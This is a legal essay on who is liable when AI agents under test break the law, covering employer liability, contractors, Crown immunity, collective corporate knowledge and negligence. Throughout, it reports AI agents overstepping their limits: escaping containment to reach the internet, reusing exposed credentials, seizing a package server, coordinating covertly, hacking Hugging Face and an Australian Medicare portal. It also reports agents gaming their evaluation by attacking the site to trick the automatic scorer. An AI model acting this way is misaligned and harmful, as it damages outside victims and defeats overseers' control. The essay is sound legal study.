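When employees act outside the scope of their job, it is usually because they have a private motive. An auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online, and in 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable because he had been pursuing a personal vendetta against the company. A comparable motive is hard to find in an AI agent, which has no wages, grudges or personal life. When Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account, it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. That would look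 suspicious in a human employee, but Mythos 5 was trying to get the number for its task.

Anthropic makes this point itself. It found no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and describes attacking an outside system as "in line with the task Claude had been given". The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look. Anthropic's account is reassuring about the models, but in a case about whether they acted within the scope of their task, it would come close to conceding that they did.

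The AISI tests had clearer limits, and OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions were not necessary for the task. In one, the model reused an access token that another laboratory's AI agent had left in public. But it was still trying to complete the exercise, and *Limpus* suggests that crossing the limits would not alone put its actions outside the job.

The scope requirement shields employers from liability for what employees do in their private lives, but it would rarely help a company whose AI agent breaks the law. The Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency during training is one of the few that may have departed from its assigned work, and even there it would be strange to excuse the developer. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) develops a separate concept for machines, the "scope of deployment". That seems the better starting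 point, because a court could look at what the company had set the machine to do without having to identify a motive for it.

### Tests run by outside contractors

A company that hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's torts. If a plumber floods the flat below, the neighbour sues the plumber, not the customer. The contractor decides how to do the work, so it is normally better placed to prevent accidents and insure against them.

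Irregular looks like an independent contractor because it is a specialist with its own test environment, and it chose the fictional company name that turned out to belong to a real website. The independent contractor rule would protect Anthropic from liability for Irregular's carelessness, but Anthropic could still be liable for any carelessness in its own instructions, checks or monitoring.

The rule gives OpenAI more protection, since Irregular was running the evaluation of OpenAI's models. Irregular told OpenAI about the incident on 29 July. AISI was even less under OpenAI's control. OpenAI calls it a testing partner, but a government institute that decides for itself how to test a company's model isn't working under that company's direction. The developers could be liable for AISI's test only because of something they did themselves, such as agreeing to remove the filters without asking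 about the network.

One of several exceptions to the rule on contractors covers dangerous work. In *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin Brothers* (1934), a company hired photographers to take pictures inside a cinema, and their magnesium flash set the curtains on fire. The English Court of Appeal held the company liable because using flash powder indoors was inherently dangerous. American courts have a similar exception for work that is likely to create a special risk unless someone takes special precautions. Telling an AI agent to hack without its filters fits that description well, but the exception generally concerns physical harm, and copied data may not count.

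In *Biffa Waste Services v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese* (2008), the English court later narrowed the exception to work that is exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take. A hacking evaluation on a properly closed network is quite safe, so it would probably not qualify. Australia's High Court rejected the exception altogether in 1986. A separate rule makes a company liable without fault for some dangerous activities, even when it does the work itself.

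Another exception applies when the hirer chose badly. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) gives the example of a store manager who hires a known heavy drinker to make deliveries, and the driver then assaults customers at their homes. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI had reason to doubt Irregular before July. A laboratory that now sends a model to any outside evaluator without asking for proof that the network is closed will find it harder to claim that it had no reason for doubt. Anthropic has promised more rigorous checks on its vendors.

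The law also treats some duties as too important to delegate. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a California driver's brakes failed because a mechanic had repaired them badly about three months earlier. The driver had done nothing wrong and could not have known about the defect, but the state's Supreme Court held her liable for the mechanic's negligence because she remained responsible for her brakes even after hiring someone to repair them. Containing a model under test is a bit like maintaining brakes, but the court relied on a statute requiring working brakes and on the risk of death or serious injury, and no comparable statute yet requires a laboratory to contain a model under test. A legislature that wanted developers to answer for their evaluators could make containment a duty they can't delegate.

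If AI agents counted as employees, the old cases about lent workers would become relevant to outside testing, because the developer trains the model and then lends it to somebody else. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver, who negligently injured a man. The hirer had told the driver what to move but not how to work the crane, and the House of Lords held the harbour authority liable. Similarly, AISI told the AI agents what to attack, while Anthropic and OpenAI had trained them in how to do it. This suggests that the developers would be liable, but AISI also chose to open the network, and the hirer of a crane rarely removes a safeguard in this way.

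### What a contract can and cannot shift

The harbour authority's contract provided that the driver was to be the hirer's servant. The House of Lords did not think this settled the matter, because the injured man had not signed the contract. Similarly, a contract between a laboratory and an evaluator can settle which of them ultimately bears the cost, but it cannot take away a victim's right to sue either of them.

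Companies usually do this with an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. If Irregular had given Anthropic one, the victims could still sue Anthropic, which would then claim the money from Irregular. If Irregular could not pay, Anthropic would bear the loss. In California, defendants who are each responsible for the same harm are generally each liable for the victim's entire economic loss, so a victim with a large clean-up bill can seek the full amount from the richer defendant.

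A contract can't shift every legal consequence to someone else. Courts generally refuse to enforce a promise to cover the cost of somebody's deliberate wrongdoing, and a company can't transfer its criminal liability to a contractor. But a contract can improve a victim's position. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 allows outsiders to enforce a term if the contract says they may, so an evaluator and a developer could promise to compensate anyone their test harms, though they have no obvious commercial reason to do so.

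Contracts are more immediately useful for deciding who checks what. After the Irregular and AISI incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets the conditions for stopping. Written terms on these points would have made the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular less likely. A court could also use them to determine which company had agreed to check the connection. But closer supervision has a drawback for the developer, because it makes the evaluator less like an independent contractor.

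Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their contracts with model providers and evaluation vendors require notice of incidents that start in a vendor's environment and reach their own, even when they have no relationship with that vendor. This is sensible advice for Anthropic's customers, but the companies in Anthropic's review that had no contract with anyone involved would have had no contractual right to notice.

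### When the evaluator is part of the government

AISI's position depends on rules that would not help a private evaluator. Under section 2 of the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, a victim can sue the Crown for a tort by its servant or agent only if that servant or agent could have been sued personally. An AI agent cannot be sued, so a victim of AISI's test would face the same obstacle as Hugging Face and would have to find a civil servant who was negligent.

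AISI's published admissions would help with that. The Act also counts independent contractors as agents of the Crown, but it does not make the Crown liable for their acts where a private hirer would not be. A negligence claim requires harm, and AISI found no real-world harm, so the point is theoretical for now.

The available remedies also differ. California wants an injunction against OpenAI. Under section 21 of the Act, a court cannot grant one against the Crown in an ordinary civil claim, but it can declare the claimant's rights. AISI stopped without a court order. According to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, it cut off all users' access to the models on the day it found the problem and briefed the authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre.

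The Crown's immunity from prosecution rests on a presumption that a statute does not bind the Crown unless it says so or necessarily implies it. In *R (Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017), a prisoner wanted the ban on smoking in enclosed public places enforced in his state-run prison. The UK Supreme Court ruled that the ban did not bind the Crown, although it thought Parliament might well have wanted the ban to do so. The Computer Misuse Act contains no general provision binding the Crown, so a prosecution of AISI itself would almost certainly fail before the court considered intent.

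Its staff have no such general immunity. A civil servant who used an AISI test as cover for hacking an enemy could go to prison. The position of one who breaks a statute while doing the Crown's work is less clear, because a court held in 1904 that a speed limit did not apply to the driver of a Crown locomotive on official duty. This hardly matters in AISI's case, since nobody there seems to have had the intent and knowledge that the hacking offences require.

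An evaluator run by the US government would have different protections. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but not for the acts of independent contractors or for decisions that involve a policy judgment. Deciding to open the internet connection, accepting less safety to make the test more realistic, might well count as such a judgment. Forgetting to close the connection would not, so the government could be more exposed to a lawsuit over that mistake than over a deliberate decision to take the same risk.

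O'Keefe and colleagues suggest Congress could create a separate right to sue the federal government, without the usual immunities, when AI agents under its control break the law. They have in mind AI agents that would commit crimes to please their superiors, but the same change would help someone harmed by a government test. They would also require proof that an AI agent follows the law before the government deploys it in a sensitive role. That requirement would be awkward for an institute like AISI, which has to run models before anyone knows how they will behave.

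## Adding together what employees knew

A company usually commits a crime through one guilty employee. At OpenAI, the warnings before the attack on Hugging Face reached different people over about two months, and perhaps no single person knew enough to be guilty. American courts sometimes apply the doctrine of collective knowledge, which treats a company as knowing everything its employees know between them. A prosecutor could use it to argue that OpenAI understood the danger even if none of its employees fully did.

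### United States v. Bank of New England

Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough, a customer of the Bank of New England in Boston, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions. Banks had to report any cash transaction above that amount. He handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and took the total in cash. The bank did not file the reports. A jury convicted it on 31 counts, and the court fined it $1.24 million.

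The government had to prove that the bank knew about the reporting duty and wilfully broke it. The trial judge told the jury to consider what the bank knew as an institution. The judge said that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, then "the bank knows them all". The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, approved this instruction in 1987. It reasoned that companies divide work and knowledge among their employees, so a company should not be able to plead ignorance merely because no single employee had all the information.

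The judge treated wilfulness separately. The jury could find that the bank acted wilfully if a particular employee had wilfully failed to do what was needed to file the reports, or if the failure to file resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference" to the law. In assessing indifference, the jury was to consider how hard the bank had tried to teach its staff the rule and check that they followed it, and how it responded when it learned of problems.

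So the jury could add together what employees knew about the rule, but it could not find that the bank acted wilfully by adding together a little carelessness from each of them. To find wilfulness, it needed separate evidence about one employee's attitude or about how the bank behaved as an organisation.

### Why intent does not add up

Later courts have mostly kept to that distinction. In 1990 a federal trial court in Pennsylvania accepted in *United States v. LBS Bank* that employees' knowledge can be combined but held that specific intent can't be. This makes sense because two employees can each know part of a fact, but it is hard to see how each could hold part of an intention.

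The D.C. Circuit went further in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had hired the company, known as SAIC, to advise it on rules for releasing and recycling slightly radioactive material. SAIC had promised to avoid conflicts of interest, but it had business relationships with companies that might profit from the rules. The government sued under the False Claims Act, a civil law against cheating the government, and won about $6.5 million.

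The trial judge had let the jury combine what different employees knew, even if none of them knew that SAIC's claims for payment were false. The appeals court ordered a new trial on the fraud claims. It objected to finding that a company had guilty knowledge by combining innocent facts known to employees who might never have spoken to each other. One employee could know about the promise and another about the conflicting business without either of them deceiving anyone.

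This ruling is bad for a prosecutor who wants to combine OpenAI's warnings to prove recklessness. Under the False Claims Act, "knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth, so the court rejected adding together what employees knew even to prove a state of mind well below intent. But the ruling interpreted one civil statute, and it does not bind the federal courts in California, where OpenAI is based.

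One of those courts was more receptive to combining employees' knowledge when it tried Pacific Gas and Electric, whose gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno in 2010 and killed eight people. The judge reasoned that a company can be said to have wilfully disregarded a legal duty to prevent violations if its employees' combined knowledge shows that it failed in that duty. In 2016 a jury convicted the company of five pipeline safety offences and of obstructing the investigation.

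The bank had a specific legal duty to report large cash withdrawals, and the gas company had one to look after pipelines. Their staff only had to know the rule and the facts that triggered it. A laboratory has no comparable statutory duty to contain a model under test, so combining its employees' knowledge would not show that it had disregarded one.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI dates the first odd behaviour to 8 May, when it unintentionally gave an AI agent in a training run a task that was impossible without internet access. The agent tried to get online through the program that supplied software packages, and failed. Over the following weeks other agents used the same program as a message board, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team observed an agent using the message board, and cases of agents going online without permission.

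On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to AI agents in a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents had taken control of the package program on 26 June and kept it until the program failed on 4 July. Responders discovered this on 5 July and shut the program down, and the hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July after repairs. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at the time or understand why communication among the agents mattered.

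| Who | What they knew | Knowledge of a risk, or only of separate facts? |
|---|---|---|
| An internal team, late May | An agent was using the message board, and agents had gone online without permission | A risk that agents would get past the limits on internet access |
| On-call staff, 27 June | Agents in a hacking evaluation were exchanging messages and moving through OpenAI's network | A risk, at least to OpenAI's own systems |
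| Incident responders, 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the package program | A risk that this part of the containment would fail again |
| Staff who reported the flaw to JFrog, 6 July | The agents had exploited a flaw that was new to the program's maker | A risk that fixing the known flaws would not be enough |
| Researchers running the evaluation | The usual safeguards were off, and the agents could work on a problem for unusually long | Separate facts, unless somebody told them about the earlier trouble |
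| Leaders responsible for incident response, early July | They did not know about the message board or see why it mattered | Separate facts at most |
| All of them together, 7 July | Agents had repeatedly got past their limits, worked together and taken over a program that OpenAI was about to rely on again | A risk that they would get online again, but not clearly that they would attack another company |

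Almost anyone who knew everything in the last row would worry. It was fairly predictable that the agents would get out again, and a reasonable person would also have asked what they might do once online.

But nobody at OpenAI seems to have connected these facts, and recklessness requires awareness of the risk itself. The boys in *R v G*, an English case about a fire behind a shop, knew they had lit a fire but didn't realize it could spread, so they were not reckless. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a company can be treated as knowing all the facts its employees knew, but treating it as having drawn a conclusion that none of them drew goes much further.

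A prosecutor would therefore do better to argue that OpenAI was indifferent as an organisation. The best evidence is that a team saw agents going online without permission in May, yet six weeks later the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't understand what was happening. The decision of 27 June would also help, because it suggests that staff had come to accept agents moving through the network during a test. However, OpenAI shut the program down on the day responders found that the agents had taken it over, and made repairs before restarting it. This response was probably inadequate, but not flagrantly indifferent.

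OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but only "with the benefit of hindsight". A civil claimant would quote this concession against OpenAI, whose lawyers would point to the hindsight qualification. Either way, the statement is better evidence of negligence than of recklessness.

A prosecutor might not need collective knowledge for the decision of 27 June, because the on-call staff knew a good deal. If one of them consciously took an unjustified risk, OpenAI could be liable for that employee's recklessness under the ordinary rule for employers. But the activity the staff saw was inside OpenAI's own network. The agents later reached Hugging Face by another route, so stopping that run might not have prevented the attack.

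The missed warning in May may have done more to cause the attack. OpenAI says the research model behind much of the attack was trained while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. On 8 July, agents using that model found a new way to set up a message board. Axios reported that models had also sometimes earned rewards in training for exploiting their environment, which can reinforce that behavior. If someone had acted on what the internal team saw in May, the model might have had less practice at escaping by July.

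On 13 May an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential, and on 26 May other agents used several more. OpenAI has no evidence that the activity on 26 May is connected with the intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed. But if any employee noticed the agents doing this at the time, the company knew before July that its agents would use outsiders' credentials without permission. That knowledge would supply much of what is missing from the last row of the table, though a log that nobody had read would not.

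By mid-July OpenAI staff also knew that somebody had broken into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. This is good evidence that the people who contacted Hugging Face had no idea their own company was responsible. Combining their knowledge with the incident responders' might have raised a suspicion, but too late to matter for a hacking charge, because the break-in had ended on 13 July.

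The AI agents knew far more than the staff did. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that examined the incident at OpenAI's request, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Forlini reports their conclusion that the agents already had a way to produce the test's answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers as honest. If courts treated AI agents as employees, as Diamantis proposes, and then added together what they knew, OpenAI would have known about the attack while it was happening. That would be a strange result, since the company's human staff learned about the attack a week later, and it is a good reason not to combine the two doctrines.

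The collective knowledge doctrine is less useful against Anthropic because it adds up what one company's staff knew, and Anthropic's incidents involved two companies. If Irregular was Anthropic's legal agent, a court could treat some of what Irregular knew as known to Anthropic. But according to the companies, neither knew that the internet connection was open, so their combined knowledge would not include that fact.

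### England and the senior manager

English courts have been much less willing to add together what different employees knew. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a shop in Northwich advertised washing powder at a reduced price. When the reduced packets ran out, an assistant put out full-price ones, and the manager failed to notice. A customer had to pay the full price, and the authorities prosecuted Tesco over the misleading price.

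Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the offence was due to "another person". The House of Lords held that the manager of one shop in a large chain was another person. He was not part of the company's directing mind, which meant the board and the few senior people to whom it had delegated its powers. This rule, called the identification doctrine, made large companies harder to convict than small ones, because a small company's owner is more likely to have handled the matter personally.

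In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, the captain had no light on the bridge to show whether they were open, and managers had turned down requests for one. When the operator stood trial for manslaughter in 1990, the judge directed the jury to acquit it. The prosecution could not prove that any one sufficiently senior person was guilty, and the law did not allow it to add several people's failings together instead.

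Parliament eventually passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, under which a company's liability depends partly on how senior management organised its activities. The Act applies only when somebody has died, so it would not cover a break-in.

For other crimes, Parliament still requires one guilty person but has widened the group of people whose guilt can make the company guilty. Since 26 December 2023, under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act, a company commits certain economic crimes if a senior manager commits them while acting within their authority. These include fraud, bribery and money laundering, but not hacking. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing the company, or a substantial part of it, or in deciding how others should manage it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends the rule to criminal offences generally,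 but does not make companies criminally liable under the extension for offences committed before it came into force.

The extension would make little difference in OpenAI's case. The head of a large research or security division might well be a senior manager, while an on-call responder would not. But the senior manager must personally have committed the whole offence, including its mental element. If OpenAI is right that its leaders did not understand the early warnings, an English prosecutor could not fill that gap with what the responders knew. An American prosecutor could at least combine what different employees knew, and could also rely on a guilty employee at any level.

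The senior-manager rule also gives companies an awkward reason to keep bad news away from senior managers.

### Australia's rules on corporate fault

Part 2.5 of Australia's Criminal Code, which applies to federal offences, deals more directly with knowledge divided among employees. It has one set of rules for negligence and another for more blameworthy states of mind.

If an offence requires negligence, a court can look at the company's conduct as a whole by adding together what any number of its employees, agents and officers did, even if no individual was negligent. The evidence can include poor supervision or a failure to provide adequate systems for getting relevant information to the people who needed it. This closely matches OpenAI's problem between May and July, when a team saw AI agents going online and responders saw them moving through the network, but the leaders responsible for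 incidents did not understand what was going on.

Employees' intention, knowledge and recklessness cannot be added together in this way. The company must have expressly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. The prosecution can prove this through the board or a senior manager, as in England. It can also show that the company had a culture that encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the relevant law. Culture includes attitudes, policies, rules and practices across the whole company or in the part where the activity took place.

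The Australian rule resembles the Bank of New England jury's question about organisational indifference, but it can cover a single department. A company cannot rely on written rules that its staff normally ignore. A research team that regularly let evaluations continue after AI agents broke their limits could have a culture of tolerating such breaches, even if the company's official policy was to stop the evaluations. One decision on 27 June would be weak evidence of such a culture.

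However, the company must have permitted "the commission of the offence". If an employee hacks a competitor because everyone in the office does it, the company shares the employee's guilt because of its culture. It is less clear that culture can create an intention to hack when no human had one. A court could read the provision that broadly, since Parliament wanted to avoid the need to find one guilty director, but tolerating sloppy containment is very different from tolerating hacking.

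### The Medicare statistics portal

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, OpenAI's research team had asked the agent to use the internet to research public spending on medicines. Before the break-in, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) places the break-in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, which was still 18 June in California. The agent took both public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records or personal information.

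OpenAI discovered the break-in during a later review of training and evaluation runs, and had recorded it internally by 12 August. It remains unclear whether this run was training or evaluation, but the answer would have little effect on a hacking charge, because the offence depends on what people intended and knew. The agent's task matters more. It was research that a student could have done lawfully, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be hacking something, so this agent's instructions are even weaker evidence that anybody intended a break-in.

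Australia's basic hacking offence can cover conduct abroad that has its result in Australia, so OpenAI's location in California does not rule out a prosecution. A prosecutor would first have to show that OpenAI caused access to restricted data, and may be able to do so. Under the Code, a person causes access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and starting the agent arguably did. OpenAI might reply that files on a public-facing server were not "restricted", since the agent needed no account or password, but the agent had to get round the portal's normal limits to reach them.

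The prosecution would then need to prove intention and knowledge, and no employee is known to have had either. It could not add together employees' conduct, because the offence does not punish negligence. It would have to rely on corporate culture, and the timing favours OpenAI. The on-call staff made their decision on 27 June, over a week after the break-in, and the discovery that agents had taken over the package program came later. Of the warnings in the table, only the internal team's observation in late May came before the break-in. A prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI already tolerated this kind of access by mid-June, and one team's observation would not be enough.

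What OpenAI learned in August can't supply the missing intention either, but it makes the company's delay harder to defend. OpenAI waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, and then emailed an address meant for security tips from the public.

Knowledge was similarly divided within the Australian government. Information Age reports that Services Australia did not notice the email until the following afternoon, and that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A rule that treated an organisation as knowing everything in its inboxes would have disadvantaged the government as much as OpenAI.

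Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said on 24 September that the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. The government does not seem to have made a referral. *Australien prüft Strafrecht für unsichere KI-Modelle* (Schock, 2026), a German news article written with AI assistance, reports, citing a letter to a parliamentary committee, that the police had received no formal referral and were not investigating. *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident.

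The government has not said whether this is because OpenAI broke no law. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes this as unclear. When a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On the known facts, the lack of intention and knowledge would be enough to explain why OpenAI was not charged.

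### Australia's proposed offence

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the break-in. One is that officials should consider reforming the criminal law. The options include criminal penalties for very serious breaches of AI regulation and a separate "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit that offence if it was responsible for developing an AI model that engaged in harmful conduct and it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

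Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The proposed offence would largely remove that argument, because it would depend on whether the company had taken reasonable steps, and the prosecution would not have to find anyone who knew. Australia's rule on adding together employees' conduct would fit such an offence well, especially if Parliament made negligence its fault element. A prosecutor could then present the May observation, the decision of 27 June and the restart on 7 July as parts of one inadequate response.

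OpenAI's repairs would still give it a plausible defence in the Hugging Face case. The Medicare case would depend on what a reasonable laboratory would have done by mid-June about agents with internet access. OpenAI had fewer warnings by then, but live monitoring might have caught the agent even without any.

The wording covers only the company responsible for developing the model. An outside evaluator that opened the network would not commit the offence, but the developer could be charged over a test that somebody else ran. In the incident at the UK AI Security Institute, that would make Anthropic and OpenAI the defendants, even though they did not control the network. They could argue that they had taken reasonable steps, but a court would have to decide how closely a developer must supervise an independent tester. Slabe's version has the opposite weakness, because it applies only if one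 company both developed and deployed the system.

The offence is still only an option for officials to study. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, along with a new regulator that could impose financial penalties. Bot Mutiny lists the duties the government is considering for AI companies, which include maintaining security controls throughout development and deployment, and managing serious risks from their models. If Parliament enacts them, these duties will be much closer to the bank's duty to report cash withdrawals. Prosecutors could then try to prove that a laboratory's staff, taken together, knew it was failing to meet a specific legal requirement, which is much easier than proving an intention to hack.

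## Paying for the damage: negligence and strict liability

Hugging Face had to find out what OpenAI's agents had touched and make its servers safe again. A civil court could make OpenAI pay for that work even if nobody committed a crime. Hugging Face would probably sue for negligence. It could also sue under the civil provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), or claim one of several kinds of strict liability, which require no proof of fault.

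### Duty and purely financial loss

To win in negligence, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, breached that duty, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. The duty seems easy to prove at first. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and a company that sets AI agents to hacking should take some care about whose computers they hack.

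The kind of loss is a bigger problem. Courts often refuse damages for purely financial harm, which is harm that does not follow from an injury to the claimant's body or property. Starting in October 2015, gas leaked from a storage well at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, for almost four months. Thousands of residents moved out, and local businesses that lost customers sued the gas company. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) because it could find no sensible line between the businesses that should be able to sue and everyone else who had lost money.

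Hugging Face could argue that its loss is not purely financial, because a server that has run an intruder's commands is damaged until somebody has checked or rebuilt it. Intel made a similar argument in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), after a former employee, Hamidi, sent critical emails to thousands of its staff. The California Supreme Court held that the time staff wasted on the emails was not an injury to Intel's computers, which had worked normally throughout. Hugging Face has a better argument than Intel had, because OpenAI's agents took control of machines they had no right to enter, while Hamidi only sent messages to a system that accepted them.

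Even if a court called the loss purely financial, California makes an exception where the two sides have a special relationship. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the state's Supreme Court let a restaurant sue its landlord's builder for profits it said it had lost because the builder was slow. The court relied mainly on the fact that the work directly affected the restaurant and the harm was foreseeable. The exception fits awkwardly here because OpenAI's test was not supposed to affect Hugging Face. Still, the fear of unlimited claims is a weak reason to reject a claim from the owner of the servers that the AI agents entered. It would be a much stronger reason to reject claims from Hugging Face's customers. If the attack had taken the site offline, thousands of companies might have lost a day's work, and they would be in the same position as the shops near the gas well.

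English courts apply much the same rule. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen cut the power cable to a Birmingham factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on four more batches that it could not melt without power. Australian courts are more flexible. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), the High Court allowed potato growers to recover for the loss of an export market after a company supplied diseased seed to a neighbouring farm. The company knew of the danger to the growers, who could do nothing to protect themselves. An Australian organisation that lost money because of a laboratory's test could make a similar argument.

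### What carelessness looks like

As evidence of breach, a claimant would point to missing precautions like those Anthropic itself said would have helped in its incidents: checking every route to the internet, monitoring the logs live, and keeping the ordinary safeguards on.

The failure to check the connection is the best evidence of negligence. A check would have taken little effort and left the test just as useful. Anthropic had also told its models that they had no internet access, so it plainly intended the network to be closed. Live monitoring would have taken more work, since Anthropic later had 141,006 runs to review, but software could have done much of it, for example by flagging runs in which a model identified its target as real.

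Switching off the ordinary safeguards is weaker evidence of negligence, because they would have stopped the models from doing what the test was meant to measure. A court would be unlikely to call this careless on a closed network, but more likely to if the testers hadn't checked that the network was closed.

A victim could probably use Anthropic's analysis of what went wrong as evidence of negligence, but not its promise to check vendors more rigorously. American courts generally do not accept later fixes as proof of earlier negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them.

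Laboratories may answer that everyone ran tests this way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has said that open internet access was common in the field, and OpenAI says every major laboratory faces the same problem. Common practice is useful evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prove it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. With working radios, the crews would have heard the forecast, but hardly any tug owners supplied them. The Second Circuit held the owner responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to take an obvious precaution.

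Negligence does not require awareness of the risk, so evidence too weak to prove OpenAI reckless becomes much more useful. Hugging Face would not need to find one employee who understood the whole situation. It could point to the warning in May that never reached the people responsible for handling incidents, and to the decision to restart the tests after two days of repairs.

An accident can sometimes be evidence of fault in itself, which helps when outsiders have trouble finding out what happened inside a laboratory. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light. A court may infer fault from that without examining the car's data. The inference is weaker against OpenAI, because its AI agents got out through a flaw nobody knew about, and that can happen even when people are careful.

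The inference of negligence works better in Anthropic's incidents, because a network that everyone believes to be closed is not usually open unless someone has been careless. The victims would not know whether to blame Anthropic or its contractor, Irregular, but a California case, *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), could help them. A patient had his appendix removed under anaesthetic and woke with an injured shoulder. He could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him, but the court let him rely on the inference against all of them and left them to explain what had happened.

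### Causation and AB 316

The victim must also show that the carelessness caused the harm. This is simple in Anthropic's incidents, because the models could not have reached anybody if they had been on a closed network. OpenAI could argue that more repair time after 5 July might not have uncovered the unknown flaw, so the AI agents would have escaped later anyway. Hugging Face would reply that a careful company would not have relied on the same program again.

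OpenAI might also argue that the AI agents' own choices broke the chain of causation. California has barred the most obvious version of this argument. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot defend a civil claim by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), advice to clients from the American law firm Alston & Bird, describes this as a policy judgment that responsibility should stay with the people and organisations that design, deploy and benefit from AI. The firm adds that AB 316 does not alter federal criminal law.

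AB 316 would stop OpenAI from arguing that the AI agents, rather than the company, caused the harm, but it does not give victims a new claim. Hugging Face would still have to prove duty, carelessness, causation and loss. The law also lets defendants bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI could therefore argue that no reasonable laboratory would have expected the agents to find an unknown flaw and then attack another company, or that JFrog, which supplied the flawed program, should share the blame. OpenAI would still use much of the evidence about how independently the agents behaved to support these arguments.

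That makes the dispute over foreseeability more important. In April, when the first of Anthropic's incidents took place, a laboratory had a respectable argument that it could not have foreseen this kind of harm. Any company that has read about the Hugging Face incident will find that argument very hard to use.

### Suing under the CFAA

Section 1030(g) of the hacking act lets anyone who suffers damage or loss because of a violation sue the violator for compensation and an injunction, normally within two years. The violation must also involve one of five listed harms, which include physical injury and a threat to public health. Most companies use the one that covers a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

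The act defines loss broadly, to include the reasonable cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring systems, as well as revenue lost while service is interrupted. Alston & Bird note that victims can recover investigation and clean-up costs. The act therefore expressly compensates for the financial harm that is hard to recover in negligence. Checking 41 servers would almost certainly cost Hugging Face more than $5,000. A small organisation whose database an AI agent had copied might have to add up its staff's hours to reach that figure. Damage to ten computers, which can turn the crime into a felony, is not one of the five harms.

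The claim still fails because the access was not intentional. Alston & Bird suggest that victims might overcome this with the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact counts as knowing it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer whether its design infringed any patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court held that this was enough to show wilful blindness, because the company believed that a patent probably existed and took steps not to find out.

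A laboratory that stopped keeping logs to avoid learning of a break-in would be in the same position. OpenAI's managers missed a great deal, but there is no evidence that they did so deliberately. Wilful blindness also substitutes for knowledge, but the CFAA's access offence requires intent.

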